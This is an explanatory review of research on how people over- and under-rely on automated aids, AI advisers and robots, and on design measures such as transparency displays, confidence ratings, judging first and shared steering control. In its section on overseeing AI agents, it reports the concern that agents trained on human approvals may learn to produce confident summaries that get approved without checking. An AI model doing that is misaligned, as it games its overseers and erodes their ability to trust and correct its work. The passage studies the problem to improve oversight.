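Earlier research suggested that an aid has to be right about 70 per cent of the time to be useful, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 49 people in which reliability started at 70 per cent and reached 100 per cent in the fourth of six blocks. This time trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. The researchers concluded that a poor start can prevent trust from recovering. That is plausible, but the second experiment used a separate sample rather than a randomly assigned group. Its participants also trusted the aid less in the first block than the people whose aid performed at chance, which suggests that early ratings had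 little to do with the aid's performance.

Trust also followed reliability more closely among people who were more confident in their own ability. The formula explains this if their confidence reflected real skill, because a skilled person learns more about the machine from disagreements with it.

Trust was again a poor predictor of behaviour. In the group whose aid improved from 50 per cent reliability, participants' accuracy rose with the aid's reliability even as their trust fell, so they were evidently still using its advice at least some of the time.

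### Physicians with a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether medical training helps people notice a failing machine. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in testing, but set its answers to be right for 90 per cent of the first ten sounds, 60 per cent of the second ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the picture of each sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

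The physicians' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline. Trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

Half the physicians had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's answer, and could then change their classification. The researchers expected this to help, but in the last block this group scored 52 per cent, against 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Scores varied so much within each group that this gap is only about 1.7 standard errors, so chance could explain it. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that judging first helped, but much weaker reason to think it did harm.

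The group that judged first provides the clearest evidence of over-reliance. Its unassisted answers did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, so neither harder sounds nor tiredness explains the decline. The AI was wrong every time in the last block, so it disagreed only with correct first answers, and physicians who switched to its answer abandoned a correct diagnosis. They had looked at the evidence and formed a view, unlike many of the people who followed wrong advice in the life-support task.

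The physicians' deference to the AI was reasonable at first, given what the researchers had told them. If a physician who is right 80 per cent of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 96 per cent of the time, the odds that the AI is right are 0.2 × 0.96 to 0.8 × 0.04, or 6 to 1.

But the number of disagreements should gradually have changed their minds. The same physician would expect to disagree with an AI as accurate as the one described in about two cases out of ten, but with an AI that is always wrong in eight out of ten. If the AI were 96 per cent accurate, the chance of eight or more disagreements in ten cases would be less than one in 5,000.

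The third block was more ambiguous. A physician would disagree with an AI that is right half the time in five cases out of ten, but a physician who was only guessing would disagree just as often with an AI that is right 96 per cent of the time. The trial procedure gave no feedback on who was wrong, and the physicians seem to have blamed themselves. In the group that judged first, confidence in their unassisted answers fell, although those answers stayed about as accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96 per cent led physicians to question their own judgement instead of the AI's.

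This result fits Lee and Moray's idea that people compare their trust in the automation with their confidence in themselves. A failing machine can lower both, and if self-confidence falls as fast as trust, reliance may not fall. The experiment is a weaker test of repetition, because the AI had only ten trials to build a good record. Reliability also fell much faster than it usually would in a hospital, which should have made the decline easier to notice.

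### Following a robot that got lost

The physicians may not have known that the AI was failing. In a virtual-reality experiment led by the University of California, Merced, participants watched a robot get lost, heard it admit its mistakes and then followed it into danger. 홍 (2026) describes the experiment in *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다*, a report for the Korean news site Insight. About 300 students explored a detailed copy of the real laboratory, guided by a robot that took two wrong turns. They then faced either a fire, with the smell of smoke and warmth from a heater, or a shooting, with recorded screams, and the robot told them to follow it.

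In the experiment, 59 per cent of participants followed a robot past a safe exit or hiding place and towards the flames or gunfire. The figure was 69 per cent for those with a humanoid robot and 49 per cent for those with a less human-looking one. People who liked robots were more likely to follow. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* also reports an overall proportion of nearly three in five.

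Even more people might have followed a robot that had never got lost, so the 59 per cent figure alone doesn't show that the robot's mistakes made no difference. An earlier experiment with a mock fire made that comparison. Twenty-six people followed a guide robot through a building, and the robot performed poorly for half of them. When smoke and alarms then simulated a fire, all 26 followed it. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) adds that some participants followed the robot even after hearing that it had broken down. With only 13 people in each group, however, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow the unreliable robot, a group of 13 would all follow it about 5 per cent of the time.

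A lack of better options does not explain the virtual-reality result, because participants could evidently find somewhere safe on their own. When the robot was off, everyone fled to safety or hid. Hong interprets this as a sign that they took the emergency seriously.

Participants may have been obeying the experiment more than the robot, and this is harder to rule out. A participant who suspects the robot is part of the plan may follow it to see what the researchers have prepared, but has no such instruction to obey once the robot is off. The researchers had the robot tell participants that its software was separate from the program choosing the events, which should weaken this suspicion but not remove it. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) acknowledges that convincing emergencies are hard to create when people know they are in an experiment.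 The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists similar doubts about the mock fire, including that participants may have known they were safe or followed the robot out of politeness.

Participants may also have excused the robot's mistakes. A robot that admits a wrong turn shows that it can recognise its own errors, and some people may have found this reassuring. But getting lost is a serious fault in a robot meant to guide people in an emergency, and politeness does not usually restore trust. In *Politeness cannot make up for robots’ errors*, participants clearly noticed when robots made mistakes and trusted them less, whether or not the robots were polite. However, they met both correct and faulty robots, which makes the faults stand out, and they rated the robots without having to decide whether to follow one in an emergency.

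Both robots in virtual reality got lost, so people who judged only by the robot's record would have followed both equally often. If the groups were about equal in size, the 20-point gap between them is far too large to be chance. The Merced researchers suggest that extreme stress narrows people's attention and makes them want to stay close to others, including a machine that seems like a well-meaning companion.

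Even a humanoid robot can lose people's trust by making mistakes. In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) report that people grow more suspicious of a humanoid robot that makes errors, especially if it is an expressive conversation partner. But a person who becomes wary of an awkward robot in a calm conversation may still follow a robot when an alarm sounds. In another study from Colin Holbrook's laboratory, which also ran the drone experiment, more than half of participants delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay, according to UC Merced.

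### When failure leads to under-reliance

Failures can also make people reject automation that would help them. Love and colleagues describe an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people could use either their own forecasts or an algorithm's. People lost more trust in the algorithm after seeing it make a mistake than in a human who made the same mistake.

This double standard may be rational, because a person may learn from a mistake, whereas a program may repeat it whenever the same conditions arise. But people over-correct if they then use their own forecasts when the algorithm's are still better.

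In the colour experiment that started at 70 per cent, the aid was perfect for the last 150 trials, so following it would have given a score of 100 per cent. Participants' accuracy stayed between 80 and 85 per cent, so they overruled correct advice at least 15 times in 100. Judged by results, this was under-reliance, but without feedback they could not know that the aid had become perfect.

People underuse good automation even before they have seen it make many mistakes. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, the AI was right nine times in ten, but the physicians using it were right only about eight times in ten. The same physicians relied on the AI too little when it was good and too much when it was useless. Neither a general tendency to trust machines nor a tendency to distrust them after errors can explain both. The physicians seem to have given the AI's advice some fixed weight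 and adjusted that weight too little, much as the people in Love and colleagues' experiment averaged near and distant advice in the same way.

### When a failure changes behaviour

Seeing automation fail changes people's beliefs about it when feedback shows that the automation was at fault. In the ship-classification results, most people's estimates changed with the aid's record, which counts against pure repetition as a general explanation of over-reliance. The results do not show that people's reliance would change too, especially among those who seemed to learn nothing.

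Timing also appears to matter. According to The Christian Science Monitor, participants in the mock fires stopped following the robot only when it made errors during the emergency itself. In one small follow-up, the robot directed six people towards a dark room with a couch partly blocking the door. Gizmodo reported that two squeezed past the couch, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the emergency exit. All six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again, even though four of them had either followed its directions or waited beside it.

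A failure during the task is also harder to dismiss than an earlier one, which an operator can treat as irrelevant to the present situation. Participants in the diagnosis experiments seem to have done this when they learned to distrust only the function that had failed. Such narrow distrust is useful if the fault is confined to that function, but it leaves people unprepared if the fault is a sign of wider problems.

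The closest evidence on shared control comes from *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping*, in which people wore a robot that helped them grip objects. Average trust rose from 69 to 86 per cent after they first used it, then fell significantly when the robot began to make errors. Yet there was no significant increase in dropped objects, completion time or reported workload, and people recovered from most errors as they happened. People who can feel a machine go wrong may therefore be able to correct it at once, without first deciding whether to stop relying on it.

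A driver with a hand on the wheel has the same advantage. The driver feels the motor's push immediately, so the motor's failures are harder to miss than those of a system working out of sight. But the driver can recognise a wrong push only with some idea of where the car should go. A driver who has stopped thinking about that will feel the pull towards the old markings and take it for ordinary steering.

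## What the explanations imply for design and training

Drivers may stop thinking about where the car should go for different reasons, and the right help depends on the reason. If watching the lane markings was rarely worth the effort, the driver needs an easier way to check them. A driver who stopped out of habit may need practice without the assistance, and one who overestimates the automated steering needs to learn where it fails. If designers misjudge the cause, their fix may have no effect or may make people rely on the automation even more.

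### Making checks cheaper

The effort explanation has the clearest implications for design. Checking is worthwhile when its expected benefit, (1 − r) × d × L, exceeds the effort it takes, c. In the earlier example of a machine that is correct 99 per cent of the time, a check had an expected benefit of 0.9 units and took 3 units of effort, so operators were right to skip it. If the designer puts the relevant gauge beside the recommendation and the effort falls to 0.5, checking becomes worthwhile, whereas a sign reminding operators to stay alert changes none of these quantities.

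*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), in its notes on earlier studies, similarly distinguishes cues that make an answer easier to verify from cues that make it look more authoritative or complete. It also describes an experiment with 400 people that compared a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. It concludes that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behavior. Making advice harder to use can change how much people rely on it without helping them tell good advice from bad.

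### Showing how the aid reached its advice

Many designers try to make automation transparent, which means showing operators how it reached a recommendation. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023). Each of 193 people, mostly students, chose between two uninhabited vehicles for 120 missions. An automated aid recommended one and showed its scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Half the participants also saw which hazards the aid had taken into account and how much it had added or subtracted for each. If it had overlooked a thunderstorm, the storm's symbol was missing from the chart.

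The aid was right 65 per cent of the time for some participants and 90 per cent for others. Participants had to choose a vehicle and say whether the aid's information was accurate. With the fuller display, they accepted a correct recommendation and judged its information correctly 94 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent with the simpler display. They also reached correct decisions faster, taking 13.5 seconds instead of 18.0. When the aid was less reliable, people with the simpler display were worse at using correct advice, and the fuller display removed this disadvantage.

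The fuller display did not help people reject wrong advice from the more reliable aid. They rejected 65 per cent of its wrong recommendations with the fuller display and 67 per cent with the simpler one. They rejected 76 per cent of the less reliable aid's wrong recommendations with the fuller display. This suggests that people read the details less carefully when the aid was usually right, but the evidence is modest because the overall interaction between reliability and transparency was not significant. The researchers did not record where people looked, so people may instead have read the details and failed to understand them.

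A similar experiment, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), had 131 students complete 200 missions each with an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time. More detail again led them to accept more correct advice but not to reject more wrong advice, and it made them more inclined to agree with the aid in general. These trials therefore give designers reason to show more of the aid's working when operators ignore good advice, but little reason to expect that doing so will help when operators accept too much bad advice.

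*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found the same pattern with richer AI advice, which included a separate recommendation for each type of input and an explanation. People followed right advice or overrode wrong advice in 66.9 per cent of cases, up from 61.8 per cent. The AI was right in 75 per cent of cases, so people would have done better by always following it. Across all versions, they overrode about 28 per cent of its correct advice and 39 per cent of its wrong advice. With the richer displays, they followed the AI more often but were no better at spotting its errors. By the payoff benchmark, which *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) also supports, these people relied on the AI too little.

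A display could draw attention to evidence that the automation is wrong. In the life-support task, some people opened a reading that showed a low nitrogen flow and later remembered it as normal. A screen that put "expected: normal" next to "measured: low" would make the mismatch harder to miss. None of the trials described here tested such a display. It would need a measurement that the automation had not already misread, and operators would learn to ignore it if it showed false mismatches.

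### Stated confidence

An aid that displays a confidence rating can show operators where a check is most useful. Suppose the aid is right 90 per cent of the time when its rating is high and 60 per cent when it is moderate, and both ratings are equally common. A check takes effort equivalent to a loss of 3 units and catches nine errors in ten, and each error caught averts a loss of 20. Without the rating, a check averts an average loss of 0.25 × 0.9 × 20 = 4.5, so the operator should check every case, for an average net gain of 1.5. With the rating, a check averts an average loss of 1.8 in the high-confidence cases, which is less than the effort it takes, and 7.2 in the others. Checking only the less confident half gives an average net gain of 2.1 per case.

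*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested this kind of rating, with the same two levels of reliability. The rating had no overall effect on accuracy, speed or workload, but when the aid was rated only somewhat confident, participants took longer and rejected more of its advice, both right and wrong. They seem to have used the rating mainly to decide how readily to agree with the aid.

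An earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter found that confidence information did reduce over-reliance among pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. When the aid's confidence was low, it was right only 25 per cent of the time, so pilots could do better simply by rejecting low-confidence advice. When advice is right 60 per cent of the time, a person choosing between two options with no other information should still accept it. Confidence ratings may therefore help most when they show that the aid is worse than guessing, and less when the operator still has to work out which advice is wrong.

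The confidence an AI states also affects how sure people feel about their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was certain and 5.6 when it was not. The type of explanation made no difference. This is a problem if the AI is often certain and wrong.

### When explanations help

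An explanation could help by letting people check the reasoning, or it could just make them more confident in the answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found signs of both in three experiments with university students, who were paid for correct answers.

In the first, 27 students tried to work out the missing panel in grids of abstract patterns. They answered alone, saw an AI's answer, then saw either a written explanation or a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. They could change their answer at each step. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent. After the explanation, their accuracy was 48.8 per cent, but their confidence, which had hardly changed until then, rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

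The second experiment used similar puzzles, with 20 people in each of five groups. The researchers chose puzzles so that the AI was right on six out of ten. People working alone scored 24.6 per cent, and those with the AI scored between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent, with no significant differences between the kinds of support. People who saw a written explanation corrected 16.2 per cent of the AI's errors, while those who saw the AI's probability for each option corrected 37.5 per cent. The differences in error correction between the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

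Written explanations did much better in the third experiment, where 80 students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was again right on six questions out of ten.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct AI answers accepted | AI errors corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
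| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Only the people who saw the AI's explanation did better than the AI alone. One likely reason is that they could compare a written argument with the question and find the faulty step, whereas in the pattern puzzles they had to translate words back into shapes. The AI's probabilities helped little because it often gave wrong answers very high ones.

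Cohen and colleagues conclude that designers should match the support to the task, but that their experiments cannot show which feature of the task matters, because the AI models and the quality of the explanations also differed. With only 20 people per group, the size of the benefit is uncertain, and even people in the best group missed more than half of the AI's mistakes. The paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction in the LSAT experiment, so one of them may be a copying error.

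The researchers also calculated that accuracy in the second experiment would have been 69.5 per cent instead of 60.5 if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was far enough ahead of the next, and otherwise kept the person's answer. This calculation was done afterwards on the same people's answers, and nobody has tried the rule on new participants. The rule would reduce errors by taking some choices away from the operator, but it wouldn't teach the operator to choose better.

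### Changing what operators repeat

Operators who repeat their last choice tend to stay in whatever mode the system starts in. A designer could start the system in manual mode, or have it ask which mode the operator wants before each task. Either change would interrupt reliance that continues only because the operator never reconsiders it, but some operators would then stay in manual mode when automation would do better. The experiments described here do not show whether changing the default reduces over-reliance.

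Regular manual control could interrupt the habit of relying on automation and preserve the skill needed to take over. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) reviews research on skill loss. In a 1958 experiment, people learned to keep a model plane level and pointing straight ahead, then returned one to two years later. For the first 15 minutes, they did worse than at the end of their original practice. Other research suggests that people retain continuous skills such as steering fairly well but forget step-by-step procedures sooner. Manual practice should therefore include the procedures for taking over. Evidence that automation itself erodes skill is scarce, partly because a good test requires some operators to give up the automation for a long time.

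Huang and Vishnoi's model of delegation shows why a fixed timetable might help. If a person has to delegate a share p of their tasks, their skill settles at

s = (1 − p)/(1 − p + Dp)

With D = 2, a person's skill ends up at one third if they delegate half their tasks and two thirds if they delegate a fifth. The timetable stops falling skill from leading to more delegation, but the person has to do some tasks that the automation would do better. The model can't predict how much practice a real operator needs.

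Practice with automation failures has better support, because one early failure in the fault-diagnosis task made people much less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. But operators may become careful only about the function they saw fail. A sensible training programme would therefore include missed alarms, wrong diagnoses and wrong actions, although this combination still needs to be tested.

Another method is to ask for the operator's judgement before showing the automation's. Buçinca and colleagues proposed this in 2021 as one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think about a decision as they make it. Operators who must commit to an answer first can't simply adopt the automation's as their starting point, and the designer gets a record of disagreements. However, this method takes time, and people may dislike it.

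The evidence for judging first is weaker than the reasoning for it. Judging first did not help physicians detect a failing AI in the heart-sound experiment. In Cohen and colleagues' first experiment, everyone judged first. People then adopted a conflicting AI answer 82 per cent of the time when they had given their own answer the lowest confidence rating, and 36 per cent of the time when they had given it the highest. Judging first may therefore protect people who are confident and right, but it also makes confident people harder to correct when they are wrong. Requiring people to collect evidence also has a limitation, because participants in Patton and colleagues' ship task collected less once the requirement ended.

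Having operators make their own judgment before they see the automation's suits diagnosis better than steering, because a driver can't state an intended steering angle every time before the motor moves the wheel. A car could ask the driver to indicate a lane before entering roadworks, but that would also need testing.

### Correcting misplaced trust

If operators trust automation too much because they don't know its limits, the designer can explain how it works. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested this with an aid that told 72 students which way to turn a simulated ship to avoid a collision. It was right 28 of the 32 times a turn was needed. In an earlier study, people had followed a similar aid 71 per cent of the time, although it was right 87 per cent of the time. This time the researchers explained beforehand that the aid considered safety,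 efficiency and the rules of navigation. Students followed its advice more and steered more safely.

The explanation may not be the only cause of the improvement. The researchers compared these students with those in the earlier study, but they had also changed the aid so that its advice took the navigation rules into account. People in the earlier study had already followed the aid more when it recommended the turn that the rules preferred. Because the experiment dealt with under-reliance, it doesn't show that an explanation makes people more careful with automation they overrate.

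Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tried to correct over-trust as it happened. They define it with two conditions:

trust in the automation > self-confidence, and person's accuracy > automation's reliability

A computer can't observe trust or self-confidence, so the method infers that a person trusts the automation more than themselves when they choose it over manual control. The designer has to estimate whether the person is more accurate than the automation. The system shows a cue when both conditions hold for the current choice and at least one of the previous two. For example, if the designer estimates that the person is more accurate, choosing automatic, then manual, then automatic control triggers a cue, but choosing automatic control once after two manual choices does not.

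People flew a simulated drone along a road and chose at each checkpoint whether to look for potholes themselves or let the drone do it, an arrangement called traded control. The drone was right 90 per cent of the time until a storm began and 50 per cent of the time after that, and a gauge on the screen showed the drop. One group received no cues, and the others received a warning sign, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea."

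The gauge had little effect by itself. People without cues inspected the road manually 15 per cent of the time before the storm and 22 per cent in the later part of it, not a significant change. Among people who got the written message, the figure rose from 17 to 63 per cent. During the storm, they were also significantly better than people without cues at telling roads with potholes from roads without them. Their accuracy was 72 per cent, against 60 per cent without cues, but accuracy did not differ significantly across the five groups.

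The change in behaviour is large enough to explain the difference in accuracy. People were right 86 per cent of the time when they inspected a road themselves in the storm, and the drone was right half the time. Manual inspection at 22 and 63 per cent of checkpoints should therefore give accuracies of about 58 and 73 per cent, close to what Okamura and Yamada observed. The experiment probably had too few people to show this reliably, because it analysed only 116 of its 194 participants. Most of the rest had flown the drone off course.

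It is less clear that the message corrected anyone's trust, because it told people that their choice might be bad, and they may have just followed a second piece of automated advice. The method would also fail whenever the system didn't detect that its reliability had dropped. Automatic inspection was faster, and the method treats choosing it to save time as over-trust. Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying the person's accuracy by a factor that reflects how much they want to do the task by hand. For someone who is right 75 per cent of the time but busy with other work, a factor of 0.6 would reduce that figure to 45 per cent, and the system would no longer warn them when they chose automation that was right half the time.

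A later trial suggests that such cues do not always help. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), people whose trust seemed inappropriate received a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully, but they did not use the aid's advice more accurately afterward. The drone message pointed to a specific choice that people could change at once, whereas this one told them to make more effort without showing where the error was.

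Changing operators' trust in automation may also do little to change how much they rely on it. Pharmer and colleagues found only a weak link between how much people trusted the ship aid and how often they followed it. They also cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens, in which the automation's reliability affected trust more than twice as strongly as it affected dependence.

### Shared or traded control in driving

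A designer can change how the driver and the automation divide the steering, rather than trying to correct the driver. De Winter and colleagues disagree in print about how to divide it. Abbink argues for haptic shared control, in which the driver feels the automation's steering as forces on the wheel. De Winter argues for traded control, and Petermeijer looks for common ground.

Abbink argues that traded control causes inattention, loss of skill and over-reliance because the driver supervises the automation and must suddenly take over. With shared control, the driver feels what the automation is about to do and can correct it without switching it off. His best evidence is a 2008 simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues, in which a sensor failed without warning just before a bend. Drivers who shared control stayed in their lane, while all those who had left the steering to the automation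 went off the road. Abbink accepts traded control once manufacturers can take responsibility for the car while the automation is driving.

De Winter replies that shared control brings small benefits and new problems. In one simulator study, it reduced drivers' average distance from the centre of a narrow lane from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres, but their speed also rose from 105.7 to 113.3 kilometres an hour. Research on learning movements suggests that physical guidance doesn't help people learn and may hinder them, so shared control could also erode skill. The forces can be too weak to feel when the driver is already on the intended path, so the driver may be unsure whether the system is on.

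His strongest evidence comes from Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulator study of emergency steering. He calculates that if the automation steers correctly in 99 per cent of emergencies and into danger in the rest, 1,000 emergencies would lead to 10 collisions when it steers alone, 55 with strong shared guidance and 228 with weak guidance. Sharing control leads to more collisions because some drivers fail to steer out of the way or resist a correct manoeuvre.

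These two simulator studies test opposite situations. Flemisch and colleagues made the automation fail at a moment when only the driver could save the car. Bhardwaj and colleagues used an emergency that left the driver little time to help, and programmed the automation to avoid the collision whenever it worked as intended. Neither study shows whether drivers still pay attention after months of feeling forces on the wheel.

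Petermeijer argues, against Abbink, that there is little evidence that physical involvement keeps a driver mentally involved, since a driver could hold the wheel while thinking about something else. In the checking rule, holding the wheel raises d, the chance of averting the loss in time, but only if the driver notices the error. Going along with the wheel's forces could itself become a habit.

Petermeijer's test-track study compared traded and shared control using the same steering algorithm, which drove the car close past a parked vehicle. Drivers with traded control took over, which switched the automation off. Those with shared control could correct the path and keep the assistance, but had to push against it. The drivers preferred shared control, although both could become annoying.

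He proposes choosing the type of control according to how complex the surroundings are. Traded control suits simple roads where the car can give early warning. One Mercedes-Benz system, for example, drives at up to 60 kilometres an hour on certain motorway sections and gives the driver ten seconds' notice to take over. Shared control suits moderately complex roads where errors come without warning, and the most complex roads require manual driving. The roadworks with two sets of markings call for shared or manual control under this rule. The rule seems a reasonable reading of the evidence, but the performance curves behind it are hypothetical.

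### People who oversee AI agents

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation makes it harder for operators to handle the problems left to them. The more the machine does, the less operators practise and the less they know about the current situation, so they are least prepared for the rare events when they must step in. Her argument implies that an operator's slow response is partly a result of the design.

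*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out many steps of a task on their own, such as editing files or making payments. Agents produce plans and actions faster than people can read them and keep asking for approval. Users come to approve without paying close attention, which developers call "approval fatigue". If developers then train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking.

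Some proposed measures would act on several causes at once. Agents could ask for approval only when an action has serious consequences, or present a finished piece of work for review as a whole. Organisations could rotate overseers, enforce breaks and have people regularly do the work without AI. They could also plant known errors in an agent's output. If an overseer reviews 50 actions a day and one in 1,000 contains an error, they will see a real error about once every 20 days, so checking almost never finds anything. Planting one error a day would give the overseer something to find and show whether they were still checking.

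Any added check can become another routine approval. An overseer who has to type a reason before each approval may soon type the same one every time. If the effort explanation is right, this is hard to avoid when overseers have too much to review. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and each takes two minutes to review properly, the overseer needs 6 hours and 40 minutes a day. An automatic filter that picked out the riskiest 20 would reduce this to 40 minutes, but nobody would see any harmful actions it missed.

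Mitchell and colleagues argue that organisations should combine measures, including some that don't depend on the overseer's alertness, such as breaks, planted errors and later audits. They acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to whatever it measures. They also argue that better explanations would not be enough, because explanations require the same attention that long use of agents wears down. Their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no trial of the combined programme. The case for reducing the number of approvals is stronger than the case for any particular new check.

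### A worked example

Suppose a worker and a robot arm fit heavy glass panels into window frames. Both hold the panel while the robot pushes it along a computed path, and the worker can resist the push. In one lift in 2,000, the robot misjudges the frame's position and breaks the glass, a loss of 5,000 units. The worker can prevent nine in ten of these accidents by first looking at an alignment mark, which takes 3 units of effort.

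Looking is worth an average of 0.0005 × 0.9 × 5,000 = 2.25 units per lift, which is less than the effort it takes, so a worker who never looks is behaving sensibly. If the designer projects the mark onto the panel and the effort falls to 1 unit, looking brings an average net gain of 1.25 units per lift.

Suppose the robot's camera has trouble with reflective frames, which make up 5 per cent of lifts. The robot fails on one in 125 of these but only about one in 9,500 of the others, so a look is worth 36 units with a reflective frame and about 0.5 with any other. Even at the original cost of 3 units per look, looking only at reflective frames gives an average gain of (36 − 3) × 0.05 = 1.65 units per lift, more than the projected mark achieves. The table shows what each explanation would add.

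| Suspected cause | Measure | Evidence from trials | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving of effort | Mark reflective frames; project the alignment mark | None; supported by calculation only | Rare failures with other frames go unchecked |
| Misplaced trust | Explain the camera's weakness; show a cue if the worker goes along without looking | Mixed: Okamura and Yamada found a benefit in traded control, but *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* found none | The worker may start relying on the cue |
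| Repetition | Practise with deliberate wrong pushes on a dummy panel; have the worker aim the panel before the robot pushes | Practice with failures helped with a diagnostic aid; aiming first is untested | Time, and resistance to correct pushes |
| Simplifying information | Replace a green "frame found" light with the outline the robot has detected | None in shared control | More to read, and possibly more agreement with the robot |

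The effort and repetition explanations have conflicting implications for ordinary frames. A worker who looks only at reflective frames goes along with the automation without checking on 95 per cent of lifts, and this could become a habit that carries over to the reflective ones. The employer could also require a look at every tenth ordinary frame. Each of these extra looks loses about 2.5 units, or 0.24 units per lift when averaged over all lifts. Looks at reflective frames gain 1.65 units per lift on the same basis, so the extra looks are worthwhile if they prevent more than about 15 per cent of the looks at reflective frames from being forgotten.

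Practice with wrong pushes can also make workers trust the robot less than its reliability warrants. If the robot pushes the wrong way in one practice lift out of 20, a worker may expect the same at work, where even reflective frames cause a failure only once in 125 lifts. The worker may then resist correct pushes and break glass that the robot would have placed safely. The trainer should say how rare real failures are, but that may weaken the lesson.

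The detected outline shows the worker evidence that the robot may be wrong, which the green light hides. But if the outline takes longer to read than the alignment mark, a busy worker will look at it less often.

Marking reflective frames is the best place to start, because it makes sense whether workers are saving effort or overrating the robot. The employer can then run deliberate wrong pushes with a dummy panel and record who looks and who resists. If workers still don't look at marked frames, effort is probably not the reason, and the next step is practice with failures. If they look but still go along with the wrong push, the display needs to show the mismatch more clearly.
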